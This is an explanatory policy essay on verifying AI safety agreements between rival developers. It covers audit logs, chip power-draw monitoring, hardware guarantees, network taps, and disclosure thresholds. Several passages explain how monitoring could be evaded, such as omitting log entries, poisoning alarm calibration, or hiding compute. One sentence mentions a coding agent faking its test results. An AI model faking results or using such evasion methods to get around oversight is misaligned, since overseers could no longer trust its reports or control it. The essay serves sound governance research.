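In the payoff example from earlier sections, North takes care only if it is more than 60% confident that South is doing the same. Suppose North starts at 50%, a careful South always gets a "yes", and a careless South gets one 5% of the time. A "yes" then raises North's confidence to 1 / (1 + 0.05), or about 95%. But a careless South could leave its unmonitored sessions out of the log. If it has an even chance of doing this unnoticed, it gets a "yes" 52.5% of the time, and a "yes" raises North's confidence only to about 66%. That is barely above the 60% threshold, so North has good reason to ask whether the log is complete.

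### Checking the chips themselves

Measuring the electricity that chips use can reveal work missing from a log. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clipped a sensor to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 chip and recorded its current while it did permitted work, such as answering prompts. A program trained on these recordings raised an alarm when the current looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, although the chip was idle for most of that time.

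*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes a program that instead learned from examples of both training and other work, and told them apart with 97% accuracy. It caught at least 99% of disguised training for three of four evasion strategies that were absent from its examples. For the fourth, according to Kimpson, detection fell to between 48% and 88% until a second test restored it. Kimpson's method doesn't need examples of cheating, but the company has to declare every kind of permitted work.

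A developer that wants to cheat can attack the method while inspectors are recording what permitted work looks like. Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples used to set the alarm threshold. The program then missed all of one kind of disguised training, without any sign of a problem. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the original recordings and later test the alarm with hidden training of their own. The experiment also used one small model on one chip, whereas companies train frontier models on many thousands of chips.

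Measuring how much computing took place is harder than recognising the type of work, because some operations use much less energy than others. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates the largest amount of hidden work that total power use can't rule out. In the worst case, this is 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity, which is possible because hidden work can use a faster number format. One schedule they tested hid at least 0.41 of capacity. With tight restrictions, including the right to repeat the declared work, the limit falls to 0.059 of capacity. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, that still equals about 590 chips working at full speed.

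The power readings would also show when South was training and how busy its customers were, so North should see only the alarms. The meter therefore needs an information barrier too.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a more ambitious approach, in which each AI chip is fitted with a separate processor that makes verifiable claims about what the chip has done. The processor sits inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. Because each side might suspect a hidden flaw in a processor designed by its rival, each could supply its own, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. Inspectors could also take devices apart at random. If they tested one in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one device from a batch of 1,000 compromised ones.

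Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid jointly trusted processors. Their proposed device would sit on the cables into and out of a data centre and hash all the traffic. Optical splitters would let both sides check the hashes. The device would not stop secret training, but it would make the finished model difficult to get out. They estimate that a small team would need a few months to develop a demonstration device.

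### What could start soon

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) groups such methods into six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own.

| Layer | What it would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | Make chips keep trustworthy records of their work | Needs research, and some existing chips may need replacing |
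| **Network taps** | Compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Needs research and new devices |
| **Analogue sensors** | Compare power use and other physical signals with the declared work | Needs research and trusted data centres |
| **Whistleblower programmes** | Let staff report violations confidentially | Could start soon |
| **Interviews** | Look for inconsistencies in what staff say | Could start soon |
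| **National intelligence** | Use spies and intercepted communications | Already exists, but only governments can use it |

Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. They are also unsure how well the layers that rely on people would work, since a violation might involve only a few loyal employees who lie well. Scher and Thiergart similarly conclude that inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but that most of the other methods need years of research.

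Both reports are mainly about agreements between governments, which have spies and the resources for elaborate deception. Companies in the same country might manage with weaker tools, because a court or regulator could punish fraud. An enclave that could not withstand a foreign intelligence service might still be good enough for OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations to inform voluntary standards.

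The layers that could start soonest protect secrets the least. An engineer explaining why a safety test ended early may have to mention the launch date or a shortage of chips, and no machine can remove these details as she speaks. For now, a neutral assessor has to hear the whole explanation and pass on only the relevant part.

### Where a yes or no falls short

Checks on declared work can miss a model or data centre that the company never declared. Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden sites as a separate task from accounting for known ones, and Cankaya and colleagues leave it out of their design. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. But developers are getting better at spreading a training run across many small sites, so inspectors might have to watch even modest data centres. A company could also rent computing power under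 another firm's name, so its suppliers' records would matter as much as its own.

A pass-or-fail result can reveal capability even if nobody sees the score. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that an agreement might require models to score below a threshold on tests of AI research ability. North would learn from a "no" that South's model had crossed the threshold. If North could keep choosing new thresholds, it could find the score to within one point in seven answers, by asking first whether it was above 50 out of 100, then above 25 or 75, and so on. The companies should therefore fix the threshold in advance and allow one answer per model. They should also test every model on a regular timetable, because a special test would suggest that South had built something unusual. Where possible, they could choose a level that both were already known to have passed,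 like the 500 grams at Los Alamos. That would work for deciding which safeguards a model needs, but not for limiting progress, because such a limit has to be above what at least one company's current models can do.

Some safety methods also make models more capable. For example, a technique that stops a coding agent from faking its test results also makes it a better programmer. An enclave could confirm that South uses the technique without revealing how it works, but North would learn nothing that helped it make its own models safer. Anthropic would find it hard to keep its promise to match a competitor's better safeguards if it only ever received confirmation that they were in use. The companies would have to decide separately which methods to share, and would probably find it easiest to share those that improve monitoring without improving the model.

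The hardest questions require judgement because, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out, AI has no counterpart to the physical measurements that arms inspectors use. A program can confirm that someone reviewed 300 flagged sessions, but not that the reviewer understood them. If the companies set a countable standard for good review, such as ten minutes per session, South could meet it by leaving each session open on a screen for that long.

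Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system that both sides trust might eventually handle such questions. It could read South's records inside an enclave, judge whether the reviews were competent, and report only its conclusion. The companies could then delete it, so that it would not remember South's secrets as a human assessor would. But North and South would first have to agree that the AI was honest and competent, and they are already trying to answer much the same question about each other's models.
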